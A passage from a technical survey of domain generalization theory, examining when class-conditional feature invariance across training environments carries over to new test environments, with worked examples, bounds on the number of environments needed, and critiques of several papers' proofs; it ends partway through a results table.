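for any mixture weights $\pi_i$. The second term depends on $T$, and they acknowledge that it is intractable. Their combined guarantee then replaces each source risk $R_{S_i}$ with its upper bound from the other sources, and this is where the alignment loss comes in. Labelled data already give an estimate of $R_{S_i}$, however, so the replacement can only loosen the bound. The distance to $T$ stays as it was. Alignment has the same role here as $\kappa$ has in the theorem of Shui and colleagues: it limits differences between risks that a developer can measure directly.

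The training method built on this analysis repeatedly takes a trial step on all sources but one, using the classification and alignment losses, then adjusts the network so that such steps also lower the loss on the source left out. Across four image collections, with one environment held out at a time, its average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training on the pooled sources and 72.6% for the best competitor. On one collection, adding only the alignment loss to ordinary training raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%, while adding only the trial steps gave 77.2%. The full method, which also mixes features from different sources, reached 81.0%.

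To check the theory, Yeom and colleagues recorded the alignment loss on a held-out environment every ten training steps. The loss correlated with the gap between error on that environment and average source error ($r=0.69$, and 0.71 after the first 200 steps). This supports the idea that class-wise distance to the new environment matters. But computing the loss required labelled images from that environment, so the correlation doesn't show that a developer can predict the gap from the sources alone. The data points also come from successive stages of the same training runs, so they are far from independent.

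### Environments as random draws

A bound can avoid depending on the distance to a particular test environment $T$ by treating $T$ as a random draw. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) does this by defining a space of environments with Wasserstein distances between them. It treats the source environments as training samples from a distribution over that space and the test environment as an unseen sample.

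The bound then relies on the assumption about the draw, where the other bounds rely on $\epsilon$ or $W_1$. The average risk over such draws can be low even if the risk is high in a rare environment, such as the hospital that sends healthy samples to the newer scanner. Shui and colleagues object that the environments may not be independent draws, and give the example of the coloured digits, where the experimenter chooses the test environment.

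## Which assumptions about the data let the invariance carry over?

A guarantee for a particular test environment $T$, rather than for an average over randomly drawn environments, requires an assumption about how $T$ relates to the source environments. The strongest guarantee comes from assuming that $T$ is a mixture of them.

### Mixtures of the sources

Suppose that every class $y$ has weights $w_i^y\ge 0$, adding up to 1, such that

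$$T(x\mid y)=\sum_i w_i^y\,S_i(x\mid y).$$

The tumour images at the new hospital then look like a random selection from the tumour images of the source hospitals. The same holds for healthy images, though the hospitals may contribute in different proportions. A representation maps each mixture of inputs to a mixture of the source feature distributions with the same weights. If $\kappa=0$, these feature distributions are identical within each class, so $T(z\mid y)$ equals them. The test mismatch is then zero, and every classifier on these features has the same balanced error in $T$ as in each source, whatever the class frequencies. If the matching is approximate, the triangle inequality gives $\mathrm{BER}_T\le\mathrm{BER}_{S_i}+\kappa$, which is the hoped-for guarantee.

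Much of this survives without invariance. The error on a class in $T$ is the weighted average of its errors in the sources, so

$$\mathrm{BER}_T\le\frac1{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_y\max_i e_{S_i}(y).$$

If a classifier misses 5% of tumours at one source hospital and 15% at the other, it misses between 5% and 15% at any mixture of the two. Invariant features would make the two rates equal, and the developer would then know the new rate exactly. They need not make it lower than 15%. Some mixture always attains the upper limit, namely the one that takes each class from its worst source. A developer who wants the lowest guaranteed error can therefore minimise the right-hand side directly, and an extra constraint on $\phi$ cannot lower the minimum. Group distributionally robust optimisation works in this spirit. It minimises the worst-case loss over mixtures of the sources, as Wu, Chen and colleagues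 (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, describe it, and needs no feature matching. (With small samples a matching penalty could still help, but the mixture argument doesn't show that.)

Published versions of the assumption often mix whole joint distributions, $T=\sum_i w_iS_i$, which makes the leftover distance in the bound of Yeom and colleagues vanish but also restricts the class frequencies. Mixing hospitals with 10% and 50% tumours can only give a frequency between those values, whereas the class-wise version also allows 90%. *Moment Alignment* (2025) uses the joint version and states that it "generally holds", for instance when each source is Gaussian. This is contradicted by the sources $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and $\mathcal N(1,1)$, whose only mixture with mean ½ has variance 1.25, so $\mathcal N(½,1)$ is not a mixture of them. In the coloured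 digits, colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the sources, so no mixture of them gives the test environment, where it matches 10% of the time.

When $T$ lies outside the mixtures, one can compare it with the nearest mixture. A theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues, which the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) presents, does this for environments that share one labelling rule. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) explains the terms of a similar bound. Making the sources hard to distinguish reduces the term for distances among them, but reducing the separate term for the distance from $T$ to the mixtures takes diverse data or strong augmentation. Matching does not remove that need, because once $\kappa=0$, all mixtures of a class's source features are the same distribution, so $T$ is a mixture in feature space only if the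 test mismatch is already zero.

The sources alone are not enough to tell whether $T$ is a mixture of them. Unlabelled test images can refute this assumption, because it requires their distribution to be a weighted sum of the distributions $S_i(x\mid y)$. They cannot confirm it, because swapping the two labels throughout $T$ could make the assumption false without changing the images.

### Features that stay invariant in the test environment

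A weaker assumption concerns only some features and lets the rest of the input change freely. A representation $\phi$ gives conditionally invariant components if, for every source and every class,

$$S_i(\phi(x)\mid y)=T(\phi(x)\mid y).$$

Generalised label shift with several sources assumes that the feature's distribution given the class is the same in every source and in the test environment, so the test mismatch is zero by definition. Even a constant feature meets this condition, so the useful assumption is that some predictive feature meets it. A label-flipping feature, by contrast, is correlated positively with the indicator of some class in a source and negatively in the test environment, or the reverse.

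Wu, Chen and colleagues illustrate both with an example that has three coordinates, two equally frequent classes and independent standard normal noise. The error rates in the table follow from a threshold at 0.

| Feature | Source means (class 1, class 2) | Test means (class 1, class 2) | Source error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 16% | 16% |
| $x_2$ | −1, 1 | 0, 2 | 16% | 26% |
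| $x_3$ | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 16% | 84% |
| $x_1+x_2+x_3$ | −3, 3 | 0, 2 | 4% | 31% |

The first coordinate is a conditionally invariant component, and the third is label-flipping. The second coordinate keeps its correlation of 0.71 with the label but loses accuracy, because both of its class means rise by 1 while the threshold stays at 0. Half of class 1 then lies above the threshold.

To infer invariance in the target $T$ from invariance across the sources, we must assume that the particular feature found in training stays invariant in $T$. It isn't enough to assume that some conditionally invariant component exists. If every source has the means in the table's second column, all four features are exactly invariant across the sources and training favors the sum, which isn't invariant in $T$ even though $x_1$ is. This is a counterexample to a footnote in which Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest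 that, if conditionally invariant components exist, invariance that a developer has verified among the sources also holds in the target.

Their main guarantee makes this dependence explicit. For any classifier,

$$R_T(h)\le\frac1m\sum_i R_{S_i}(h;\hat w_i)+\frac1m\sum_i\|w_i-\hat w_i\|_\infty+\Psi .$$

The first term is the source risk with each error on class $y$ multiplied by an estimate of $T(y)/S_i(y)$, and the second is the error in those estimates. Within a class, a classifier on these features may give a particular answer more or less often on $T$ than on a source, and $\Psi$ is the largest such difference over all classes and sources. $\Psi$ never exceeds the largest test mismatch. The proof weights each source's class errors by the test class frequencies, so only changes within the classes remain.

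The differences among the sources do not appear in this theorem, but they do appear in a further result for a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which environments shift the class means (see the next section). In that model, if $T$ shifts the means only in directions in which the sources also differ, $\Psi$ is at most a multiple of the differences that remain among the sources' features.

A classifier that relies on unshifted features alone loses little accuracy if there are many of them. Suppose each feature has class means half a noise standard deviation on either side of zero. The best classifier then misclassifies 16% of inputs with four such features and 2.3% with sixteen. For a model of this kind, Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap to the best linear classifier for $T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of unshifted features.

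Their simulations agree with the theory, including where the assumption fails. One had eleven sources and nine features, six of which moved between environments. Ordinary training on the pooled sources gave 78.5% accuracy on the sources and 58.6% on the test environment, while the class-conditional penalty gave 75.2% and 75.7%. The three fixed features allow a balanced accuracy of at most 75.6%, which the penalised classifier about matched. In another simulation, all ten features moved, and the penalised classifier had 87.4% accuracy on the sources but 55.9% on the test environment, hardly better than the 54.4% from pooled training.

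### What unlabelled test data contribute

Unlabelled inputs from $T$ allow three things that the sources alone do not, each of which presupposes a feature that really is invariant there.

They give the class frequencies for the weights. In the simulation with nine features, one class fell from 50% of the examples in the sources to 10% in the test environment, and reweighting raised the penalised classifier's test accuracy from 75.7% to 90.4%. But always predicting the common class would score 90% on that test. The reweighted classifier must have done almost exactly that, since it was only 50.3% accurate on the balanced sources.

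They can also expose a bad classifier. Let $h_{\rm inv}$ be a classifier with the same class-wise behaviour in $S$ and $T$, and let the class frequencies be equal in both. Then for any other classifier $h$,

$$R_T(h)\ \ge\ R_S(h)+\Pr_T(h\ne h_{\rm inv})-\Pr_S(h\ne h_{\rm inv})-2R_S(h_{\rm inv}).$$

Counting the disagreements of $h$ with $h_{\rm inv}$ instead of the errors of $h$ changes the total by at most the number of errors $h_{\rm inv}$ makes, and the error rate of $h_{\rm inv}$ is the same in both environments. In the three-coordinate example, let $h_{\rm inv}$ use $x_1$ and $h$ use $x_3$. They disagree on 26.7% of source inputs and 73.3% of test inputs, so the test error of $h$ is at least 31%, compared with 16% on the source. The true test error is 84%, so the bound is loose, but it detects the increase in error without any test labels.

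Finally, unlabelled inputs can help to find further invariant features. Marginal matching cannot distinguish $x_1$ from $x_3$, as in the earlier example of Johansson and colleagues. Wu, Chen and colleagues instead match a candidate feature jointly with a known invariant feature. Since $x_1$ and $x_3$ usually have equal signs in the source and opposite signs in the test environment, joint matching with $x_1$ rejects $x_3$. For linear features and equally frequent classes, they prove that the result is conditionally invariant between source and test if the trusted feature has a different mean in every class. The procedure depends on the trusted feature being invariant, and a developer who wrongly trusted $x_3$ would reject $x_1$ by the same comparison.

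### Stable features with a fixed distribution in each class

The compensating stains worked because the stable feature $x_c$ had different distributions within a class in the two sources. Mahajan and colleagues therefore ask what happens when $P(x_c\mid y)$ is the same in every environment and $x_c$ determines the label without noise. Their Proposition 1 states that a class-conditionally invariant representation $\Phi$ then generalises and satisfies

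$$H(d\mid x_c)=H(d\mid\Phi,x_c),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the environment $d$. In words, once $x_c$ is known, $\Phi$ carries no further information about the environment.

The proof has four steps:

1. Invariance of $\Phi$ gives $H(d\mid y,\Phi)=H(d\mid y)$.
2. The assumption on $x_c$ gives $H(d\mid y)=H(d\mid y,x_c)$.
3. From these, Mahajan and colleagues infer $H(d\mid y,x_c)=H(d\mid y,x_c,\Phi)$.
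4. Since $x_c$ determines $y$, one can drop $y$.

Step 3 does not hold in general. Suppose $x_c$ consists of the shape of the nuclei, which determines the diagnosis, and the size of the cells, which is large or small with equal probability in each class. In one source a tint appears only on large cells, and in the other only on small cells. Half of the images in each class have the tint in both sources, so a representation that consists of shape and tint has $\kappa=0$. Yet size and tint together identify the source. Mahajan and colleagues justify the step by noting that $x_c$ cannot be a common effect of the environment and the representation. That is enough when the independence in step 1 comes from missing arrows in the causal graph. Here it arises because the sources differ in opposite ways on large and small cells, and these differences cancel within each class. A matching penalty does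 not distinguish the two cases.

Even where the equation holds, its meaning depends on which environments $d$ covers. If $d$ covers only the sources, the equation allows the tint as a feature, because the tint does not help tell apart the two hospitals that send suspicious samples to the newer scanner. A classifier that uses the tint fails at the third hospital. If $d$ also covers $T$, the premise already requires $\Phi$ to be invariant in $T$, which is the assumption of the previous subsections.

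If $P(x_c\mid y)$ is fixed, the right representation satisfies the constraint, so the penalty does not push training to discard it. But the constraint may not select that representation. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge this gap with synthetic data in which one feature predicts the label through alternating bands, in the same way everywhere. A simpler feature separates the classes perfectly in one source, but uninformative noise replaces it in 10% of cases in the other source and in all cases at test time. Class-conditional methods still relied on the simpler feature (a later section gives the results).

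They explain that the simple feature can also satisfy the constraint after a slight shift of its distribution. A useful representation of that feature alone cannot satisfy the constraint exactly, because the noise would have to look like both class 1 and class 0, which would make the classes look alike. But the distribution of the feature's sign differs between the sources by a total variation distance of only 0.05 in each class. A penalty of moderate weight therefore adds very little loss for such a feature, which is enough to explain the failure. A developer also cannot check the premise directly, because $x_c$ is unobserved.

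### The direction of cause

Causal reasoning gives a reason to expect some feature distributions to stay fixed. If a disease causes tissue to look the way it does, one process determines how many patients have the disease and another determines how diseased tissue looks. A new hospital can change the first without changing the second, which leaves $P(x\mid y)$ the same. If the hospital also uses a different stain, features that the stain doesn't affect keep their distribution given the diagnosis.

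If the features produce the label instead, the separate processes are $P(x)$ and $P(y\mid x)$. The earlier argument from Bayes' rule then applies in reverse, so a new mix of inputs usually changes $P(x\mid y)$ even though the rule that produces labels stays the same. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) states that $P(X\mid Y)$ is typically not invariant under changes in $P(Y)$ when $Y$ is an effect of $X$. Requiring class-conditional features to match across environments can then remove useful information, as an example in a later section shows.

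The causal direction between label and input isn't always obvious. A tumour affects how an image looks, but a pathologist assigns the recorded label by looking at the image, which is why Mahajan and colleagues include both a true label and a recorded one in their causal graph.

Knowing the causal direction also doesn't tell us which features stay fixed across environments. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) formalises the favourable case by requiring the same causal graph, including unobserved variables, to hold in every environment. The paper adds that it is not obvious whether this definition alone suggests any useful algorithm.

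*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) gives medical records as an example of data that can mix several causal structures. They can include symptoms that a disease causes, biomarkers that share a genetic cause with the diagnosis, and vital signs that respond to both the disease and its unobserved severity. The paper assigns feature-conditional invariance to the symptoms, label-conditional invariance to the biomarkers and marginal invariance to the vital signs. Its method measures how far the features violate each condition and gives most weight to the one that predictive features can satisfy. The method needs sources diverse enough to distinguish the structures. If some classifier makes no errors on the sources, they may not be diverse enough, because the classifier's predicted label satisfies both feature-conditional and label-conditional invariance,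 whatever the causal direction.

### When the label's own mechanism changes

The hardest case in this group has features on both sides of the label, with a changing rule for how the causes produce it. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, show that part of the structure can still carry over. They look for a factorisation

$$P_e(y\mid x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi_e(x)\big),$$

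in which $\rho_y$ is the same in every environment $e$, while $\psi_e$ may change but can be estimated without labels.

Suppose that age affects both the risk of a disease and the level $c$ of a blood marker, and that the disease raises the marker. Let $g_1(x)$ and $g_0(x)$ be the average marker levels at age $x$ with and without the disease, and let these be the same everywhere. The overall average at that age in the new hospital is a mixture of the two, so

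$$P_T(y=1\mid x)=\frac{\mathbb E_T[c\mid x]-g_0(x)}{g_1(x)-g_0(x)} .$$

If the marker's averages for the two diagnoses at age 60 are 8 and 2, and the new hospital's patients of that age average 5, half of them have the disease. This estimates the class frequency as before, but separately at each age. The distribution of a feature given the label is again invariant, but only among patients of the same age. The marker's distribution given the diagnosis alone can change with the patients' ages.

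The conditions are fairly strict. The marker must be a direct effect of the label, with the same mechanism and noise in all environments. The conditioning features must include the marker's other direct causes and exclude all effects of the label. With $k$ classes, the basic method needs $k-1$ such markers, whose averages must differ enough between classes to make the equations solvable. If a mechanism varies among the sources, this can be detected from the source data, but the bound on test risk also depends on how much the mechanism changes between a source and $T$. The method needs unlabelled test inputs, so it solves an adaptation problem.

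In two-class simulations, Goddard and Xiang sampled the label-generating coefficients between 1 and 2 for training and between −4 and 0 for testing. Their method averaged about 95% accuracy, against about 45% for an ordinary neural network. They also used measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose sensors record a lamp's light after it passes through polarisers. The task was to classify the brightness of the lamp's green component into three levels, with environments that restricted it to low, medium or high values. The neural-network version of the method beat every baseline for all three choices of test environment. These interventions changed the label without acting directly on its effects, so the experiment supports the method where its central assumption holds. Goddard and Xiang note that the general problem of adaptation, when the features include both causes and effects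 of the label, remains open.

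## How many training environments are needed, and how different must they be?

A feature that is exactly invariant across the training environments can still change in the test environment. Adding a training environment may reveal that such a feature varies, and in a linear model one can calculate how many environments are needed to reveal all such features.

### A linear model

Let the spurious features form a vector $z$ with $d_s$ components. Given the label $y$, which is +1 or −1, $z$ is Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ in environment $e$ and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each component. The noise is the same everywhere. A linear representation picks a direction $w$ and extracts

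$$w\cdot z\mid y\ \sim\ \mathcal N\big(y\,w\cdot\mu_e,\ \sigma^2\|w\|^2\big).$$

Only the mean depends on the environment, so this feature is invariant across $m$ sources exactly when

$$w\cdot(\mu_i-\mu_1)=0\quad\text{for } i=2,\dots,m.$$

These are at most $m-1$ conditions on $d_s$ unknowns, so some non-zero $w$ satisfies them when there are $d_s$ sources or fewer. If the source means are also linearly independent, some $w$ gives $w\cdot\mu_i=1$ in every source, which makes the feature predictive as well as invariant.

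Suppose a classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot z$, where $z$ contains two spurious features and $w=(1,1)$. If the noise in each feature is independent and has standard deviation 0.5, the noise in $w\cdot z$ has standard deviation 0.71.

| Environment | Mean $\mu$ | $w\cdot\mu$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 92% |
| Source 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 92% |
| Test | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.2% |

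Adding a stable feature doesn't prevent the failure. A feature with mean $y$ and noise of standard deviation 1 in every environment gives 84% accuracy alone. The best source classifier combines it with $w\cdot z$ and reaches 96% in both sources, but only 4% in the test environment. The combination is also invariant across the sources, so it scores better on the training objective than the stable feature alone.

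Adding a third source with mean (1, −1) solves the problem. The three means require $w_1=w_2$ and $w_2=0$, so $w=0$. The representation can then use only the stable feature, which is 84% accurate in all environments.

Where the third mean lies matters more than how far it is from the other two. A source at (2, −1) is further from both original sources than (1, −1) is, but $w\cdot\mu$ is still 1, so matching does not rule out the flawed direction $w$. A source at (0.55, 0.55) does rule out $w$ in principle, because $w\cdot\mu=1.1$. But the total variation distance between the feature distributions is only 0.056 in each class, and with a moderate penalty weight, the gain in source accuracy may outweigh the penalty for that mismatch.

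### The affine hull of the source means

The affine hull of the source means is the set of all points

$$\sum_i a_i\mu_i\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_i a_i=1,$$

where the weights may be negative. For two means it is the whole line through them, and for three means that are not on one line it is a plane. Suppose that $\mu_T$ lies in this set and that $w\cdot\mu_i=c$ in every source. Then

$$w\cdot\mu_T=\sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot\mu_i)=c\sum_i a_i=c,$$

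so every invariant linear feature has a test mismatch of zero. The condition is also necessary. If $\mu_T$ lies outside the hull, part of $\mu_T-\mu_1$ is orthogonal to all the differences between source means. Choosing that part as $w$ gives a feature that is invariant across the sources and changes in $T$.

Averaging the source means with non-negative weights reaches only the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas their affine hull is the whole line through those points. At the test mean (3, −2), which is $3\mu_1-2\mu_2$, the invariant direction (1, 1) keeps its 92% accuracy. The direction (1, 2), which is not invariant, is 81% accurate in the first source and 96% in the second, but 19% accurate at (3, −2). For mixtures of the sources, the worst source error limits the test error even without invariance. It does not outside the segment, so matching has a real advantage there.

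The number of training environments needed depends on how many ways the environments vary, as well as on how many features there are. Suppose a network has 1,000 features, but the class means differ between hospitals along only two directions, one for stain strength and one for scanner brightness. All the means then lie in one plane, and three training hospitals whose means span that plane are enough. A hospital with a third kind of change, such as a new way of cutting the tissue, can have means outside the plane.

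### Theorems for linear representations

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed almost the same model, with invariant and spurious Gaussian features and unlimited data from each training environment. The noise variance of the spurious features may differ between environments. Their theorems concern invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which requires one classifier on top of the features to be optimal in every training environment, a form of label-conditional invariance.

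When everything is linear, the outcome provably changes at $d_s$ sources. With more than $d_s$ sources, and apart from degenerate cases, every representation that allows a non-zero common classifier uses only invariant features. With $d_s$ or fewer sources and linearly independent means, some representation uses spurious features, satisfies the constraint and has a lower source risk than the best invariant classifier. The best solution to the training problem therefore uses spurious features.

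The optimal weight on $w\cdot z$ is proportional to $w\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, so the constraint requires this ratio to be equal in all sources. This is again possible when there are no more equations than unknowns. In the two-source example the variances are equal, and $w=(1,1)$ satisfies both this constraint and feature-conditional invariance. A further theorem gives conditions under which a classifier that uses only spurious features does better in the sources than the invariant one, as in the example (92% against 84%).

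*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) solves the same model without a penalty. Its first algorithm, ISR-Mean, computes the average input of class +1 in each source, finds the directions in which these averages do not vary, and trains an ordinary classifier on those directions. If there are $d_s+1$ sources and none of their means is an affine combination of the others, the directions span exactly the invariant features. In the example, the three averages lie in a plane, and the direction perpendicular to it is the stable feature. With only two sources, the averages determine a line, and the directions perpendicular to it include the flawed one.

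The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only two sources if the spurious noise has a different variance in each. It subtracts one source's covariance matrix for class +1 from the other's, which cancels the contribution of the invariant features and leaves only that of the spurious ones. A difference in noise variance also helps feature matching in the example. If the noise in source 2 were 0.6 instead of 0.5, $w\cdot z$ would have equal means but unequal variances in the two sources, so exact matching would rule it out.

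Having more classes also reduces the number of training environments needed. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that $\lceil d_s/k\rceil+1$ environments are enough for $k$ classes, because each class adds its own conditions on $w$. When two classes have means $+\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, they both give the same condition, so the count of $d_s+1$ for two classes is partly due to this symmetry.

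*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) gives a result specifically about feature-conditional matching. It assumes that the covariance matrix of the spurious features in each environment is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one, so the environments differ in many unrelated ways. The algorithm divides the training environments into groups. In the first group, it finds the largest set of directions whose class-wise second moments match across environments, and discards the other directions. It then repeats the search on each new group, within the directions that remain, and trains a classifier only at the end.

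A block of $k$ spurious directions has roughly $k\,d_s$ free numbers but must satisfy about $k^2/2$ equations for every added source, so adding sources soon rules out large blocks. Each round uses a new group of sources, because directions that match by chance on one group are unlikely to match on the next. Each round at least halves the number of spurious directions, so about ten rounds remove 1,024 of them. The number of sources needed grows only with the logarithm of $d_s$, and the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as $d_s$ grows.

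| Method | What must differ between sources | Number of sources that suffices | For $d_s=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear case | Means, apart from degenerate cases | $d_s+1$ | 1,001 |
| ISR-Mean | Means | $d_s+1$ | 1,001 |
| ISR for 10 classes | Means of each class | $\lceil d_s/10\rceil+1$ | 101 |
| Iterative feature matching | Whole covariance matrices, at random | Order of $\log d_s$ | Constant not given |
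| ISR-Cov | Noise variance | 2 | 2 |

The smaller numbers come from stronger assumptions about how environments differ. Chen and colleagues note that a simple algorithm would need only a constant number of sources in their model too, but they call it extremely brittle. They also prove that the other methods can still fail under the richer variation. With $d_s$ or fewer sources, IRM can still accept spurious features. In some cases, every linear classifier above a certain source accuracy is wrong at least half the time once the spurious means change sign.

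Simulations agree with these counts when the data follow the model. When Wang and colleagues simulated data with five invariant and five spurious features, ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor with six or more training environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with two or more if the variances differed. They also applied both methods to features from a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with water and land backgrounds as the two environments. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and to 82.5% with ISR-Cov. But both backgrounds also occur in the test images, so this experiment measures robustness to new proportions of known environments.

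### Non-linear representations

All these counts assume a linear representation. A sufficiently flexible representation can match across any finite number of sources and still fail on a new environment, even in the Gaussian model. Suppose the class distributions of the sources and one test environment are all different Gaussians with the same covariance. By Lyapunov's theorem, the lists of probabilities that these distributions give to a set $A$ fill a convex region as $A$ varies. The distributions are linearly independent, so this region extends in every direction around the point where all probabilities are ½. Therefore, for some small $\eta > 0$, some set $A$ has probability $½+\eta$ for class +1 and $½-\eta$ for class −1 in every source, and the reverse in the test environment. The binary feature "$z$ lies in $A$" is exactly invariant across the sources, but it predicts the label slightly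 better than chance there and slightly worse than chance in the test environment.

The margin $\eta$ may be tiny, but near-invariance can hide a large failure, as in the construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues mentioned earlier. Their predictor uses only invariant features inside balls around the source means and all features outside. For noise of variance 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

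$$p=\exp\big(-d_s\min(r-1,(r-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $r>1$ sets the radius. With 200 spurious features and $r=2$ this is about $10^{-11}$, far too little for a finite training set to reveal. Now let the test mean be at least $(\sqrt r+\delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ away from every source mean and its mirror image. The share of test inputs on which the predictor still ignores the spurious features is then at most

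$$q=\frac{2m}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}.$$

For 100 sources and $\delta=3$, $q$ is about 0.5%, and for 200 sources it is 0.9%. Adding sources helps very slowly unless they come close to the new environment. The theorem concerns the IRM penalty, but the same predictor would avoid a feature-matching penalty too, since its features differ from perfectly invariant ones only on a share $p$ of the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the sources would have to cover the space of possible environments, and that plain training would then generalise just as well.

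Adding training environments does not help if the constraint is too weak. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and proves that the practical version of IRM, which restricts the classifier to linear functions, can fail to find the invariant predictor even with infinitely many environments. In one example, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. When colour disagrees 90% of the time at test, the squared loss is 0.38 for this version of IRM, 0.28 for plain training and 0.18 for the predictor based on shape. Exact feature-conditional matching would need only these two environments, because shape is the only informative function of the two bits that has the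 same distribution given the label in both. However, the difference that rules out colour is small, with a total variation distance of 0.05.

### Environments as random draws

The results so far concern predictors that work in every environment the model allows. If the training and test environments are random draws from one population, as in the average-risk bound described earlier, we can instead seek a classifier that works in most of that population, which requires fewer assumptions.

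*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) determines almost exactly how many training environments must be drawn to find a classifier whose error exceeds $\tau$ in only a small share of environments. The paper assumes that some classifier in the class under consideration has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment. Its learner minimises the largest error across the training environments and uses no invariance constraint.

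The answer depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. A set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it in two, some classifier has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ throughout the first part and above $\tau$ throughout the second. The dimension $D$ is the size of the largest such set. A large $D$ means that good results in some environments reveal little about the others. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ sources, and with accurate estimates of the source errors,

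$$\Pr_{e}\big(\text{error in } e>\tau\big)\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{D\log^2 m+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no other learner could do much better in general, although this bound applies to a slightly stricter error threshold and a slightly enlarged family of environments. $D$ is at most of order $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, the usual measure of a classifier class's flexibility, but it can be much smaller. If every environment is close to one of a few representatives, meaning that classifiers have similar errors in both, $D$ is at most the number of representatives.

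In the linear model, $D$ need not grow with the number of spurious features. Let the noise have standard deviation 1, let each environment's mean vector, including the stable features, have length at most 3, and set the two error thresholds at 10% and 30%. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the error is below 10% when $w\cdot\mu$ exceeds 1.28 and above 30% when $w\cdot\mu$ is below 0.52. Shattering $n$ environments therefore requires directions that separate every subset of their means from the rest by a gap of 0.76. A standard margin argument gives $n\le(3/0.38)^2$, so $D$ is at most 62 whether there are 100 spurious features or 100,000. With 100,000 spurious features, recovering the invariant features from the means alone would take 100,001 training environments.

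A guarantee for most of the population still allows failure in rare environments. If 1% of hospitals have a reversed correlation, 50 randomly drawn hospitals include none of them with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The learner may then choose a classifier that fails in every hospital with the reversed correlation, and the guarantee still holds. Validation has the same limit. If a finished classifier passes in $n$ fresh random hospitals, we can be 95% confident that it fails in at most about $3/n$ of the population. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 300 hospitals, and no finite number lowers it to zero.

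Success in most environments is still a stronger guarantee than a low average error. Dwork and colleagues compare a classifier with 30% error in every environment to one with 0% error in half of the environments and 50% in the other half. Plain training selects the second because its average error is only 25%, while minimising the largest error across the source environments selects the first.

### Samples within each environment

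These guarantees also require enough data in each source to estimate its error. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) splits a total failure probability of $\delta$ between the two kinds of sampling. Half covers the draw of the environments, and the other half is divided equally among the $m$ sources. Each source therefore needs enough samples for its error estimate to fail with probability at most $\delta/(2m)$. In standard results, this sample size grows only with the logarithm of $m$.

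Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, argues that the requirement falls as sources are added. For losses of at most 1, a tolerance $\eta$ and an average of $N$ samples per source, the proposed criterion is

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta^2 m}+\frac{C\,v}{\eta\,\rho},$$

where $\rho$ reflects how clear-cut the labels are and $C$ grows slowly with $N$. The first term shrinks as $1/m$, and the second is a floor that no number of sources can lower.

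The proof does not support this criterion because it assumes that one classifier trained on all sources has an average training loss no higher than if each source had its own best classifier. The shared classifier's loss can't be lower, and it can be higher. For example, if half of the sources label every input 1 and the others label every input 0, each source has a perfect classifier of its own, but any shared constant answer is wrong half the time, however large $N$ is. If the same classifier is best in every source, the quantity that the theorem bounds can't be positive, with or without the criterion.

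Zheng's bound for unseen environments also contains the divergence between sources and targets, which cannot be measured during training. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), a companion paper on regularised training with few samples, gives a bound that includes $2\sqrt2$ times the average square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between source and test environments. For coloured digits with mismatch rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in the sources and 0.9 at test, this term is about 1.6, so the bound does not constrain a loss that is already at most 1. Collecting more samples from the same sources does not reduce this term.

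### Do larger differences help plain training?

The linear model shows why differences among sources help a method that matches the sources. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) make the broader claim that larger differences also bring plain training closer to invariant prediction. Their main theorem assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of difference between distributions, is at most $\alpha$ for any two sources. It bounds the share of sources in which an estimated classifier departs noticeably from the correct labels, and the bound falls as $\alpha$ rises.

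But $\alpha$ is only an upper limit on the differences. Identical sources satisfy the assumption with the largest $\alpha$ that the theorem permits, so they get the same bound as very different ones. The theorem also covers any estimate, including a fixed wrong answer that ignores the data, so it cannot be correct as stated.

Zheng and Teng's experiments do show an improvement. They trained networks on coloured digits and raised the mismatch rate between colour and label in the second source from 0.2 to 0.5, while keeping it at 0.1 in the first source and 0.9 in the unseen environment.

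| Result | Sources at 0.1 and 0.2 | Sources at 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, first source | 83.6% | 76.3% |
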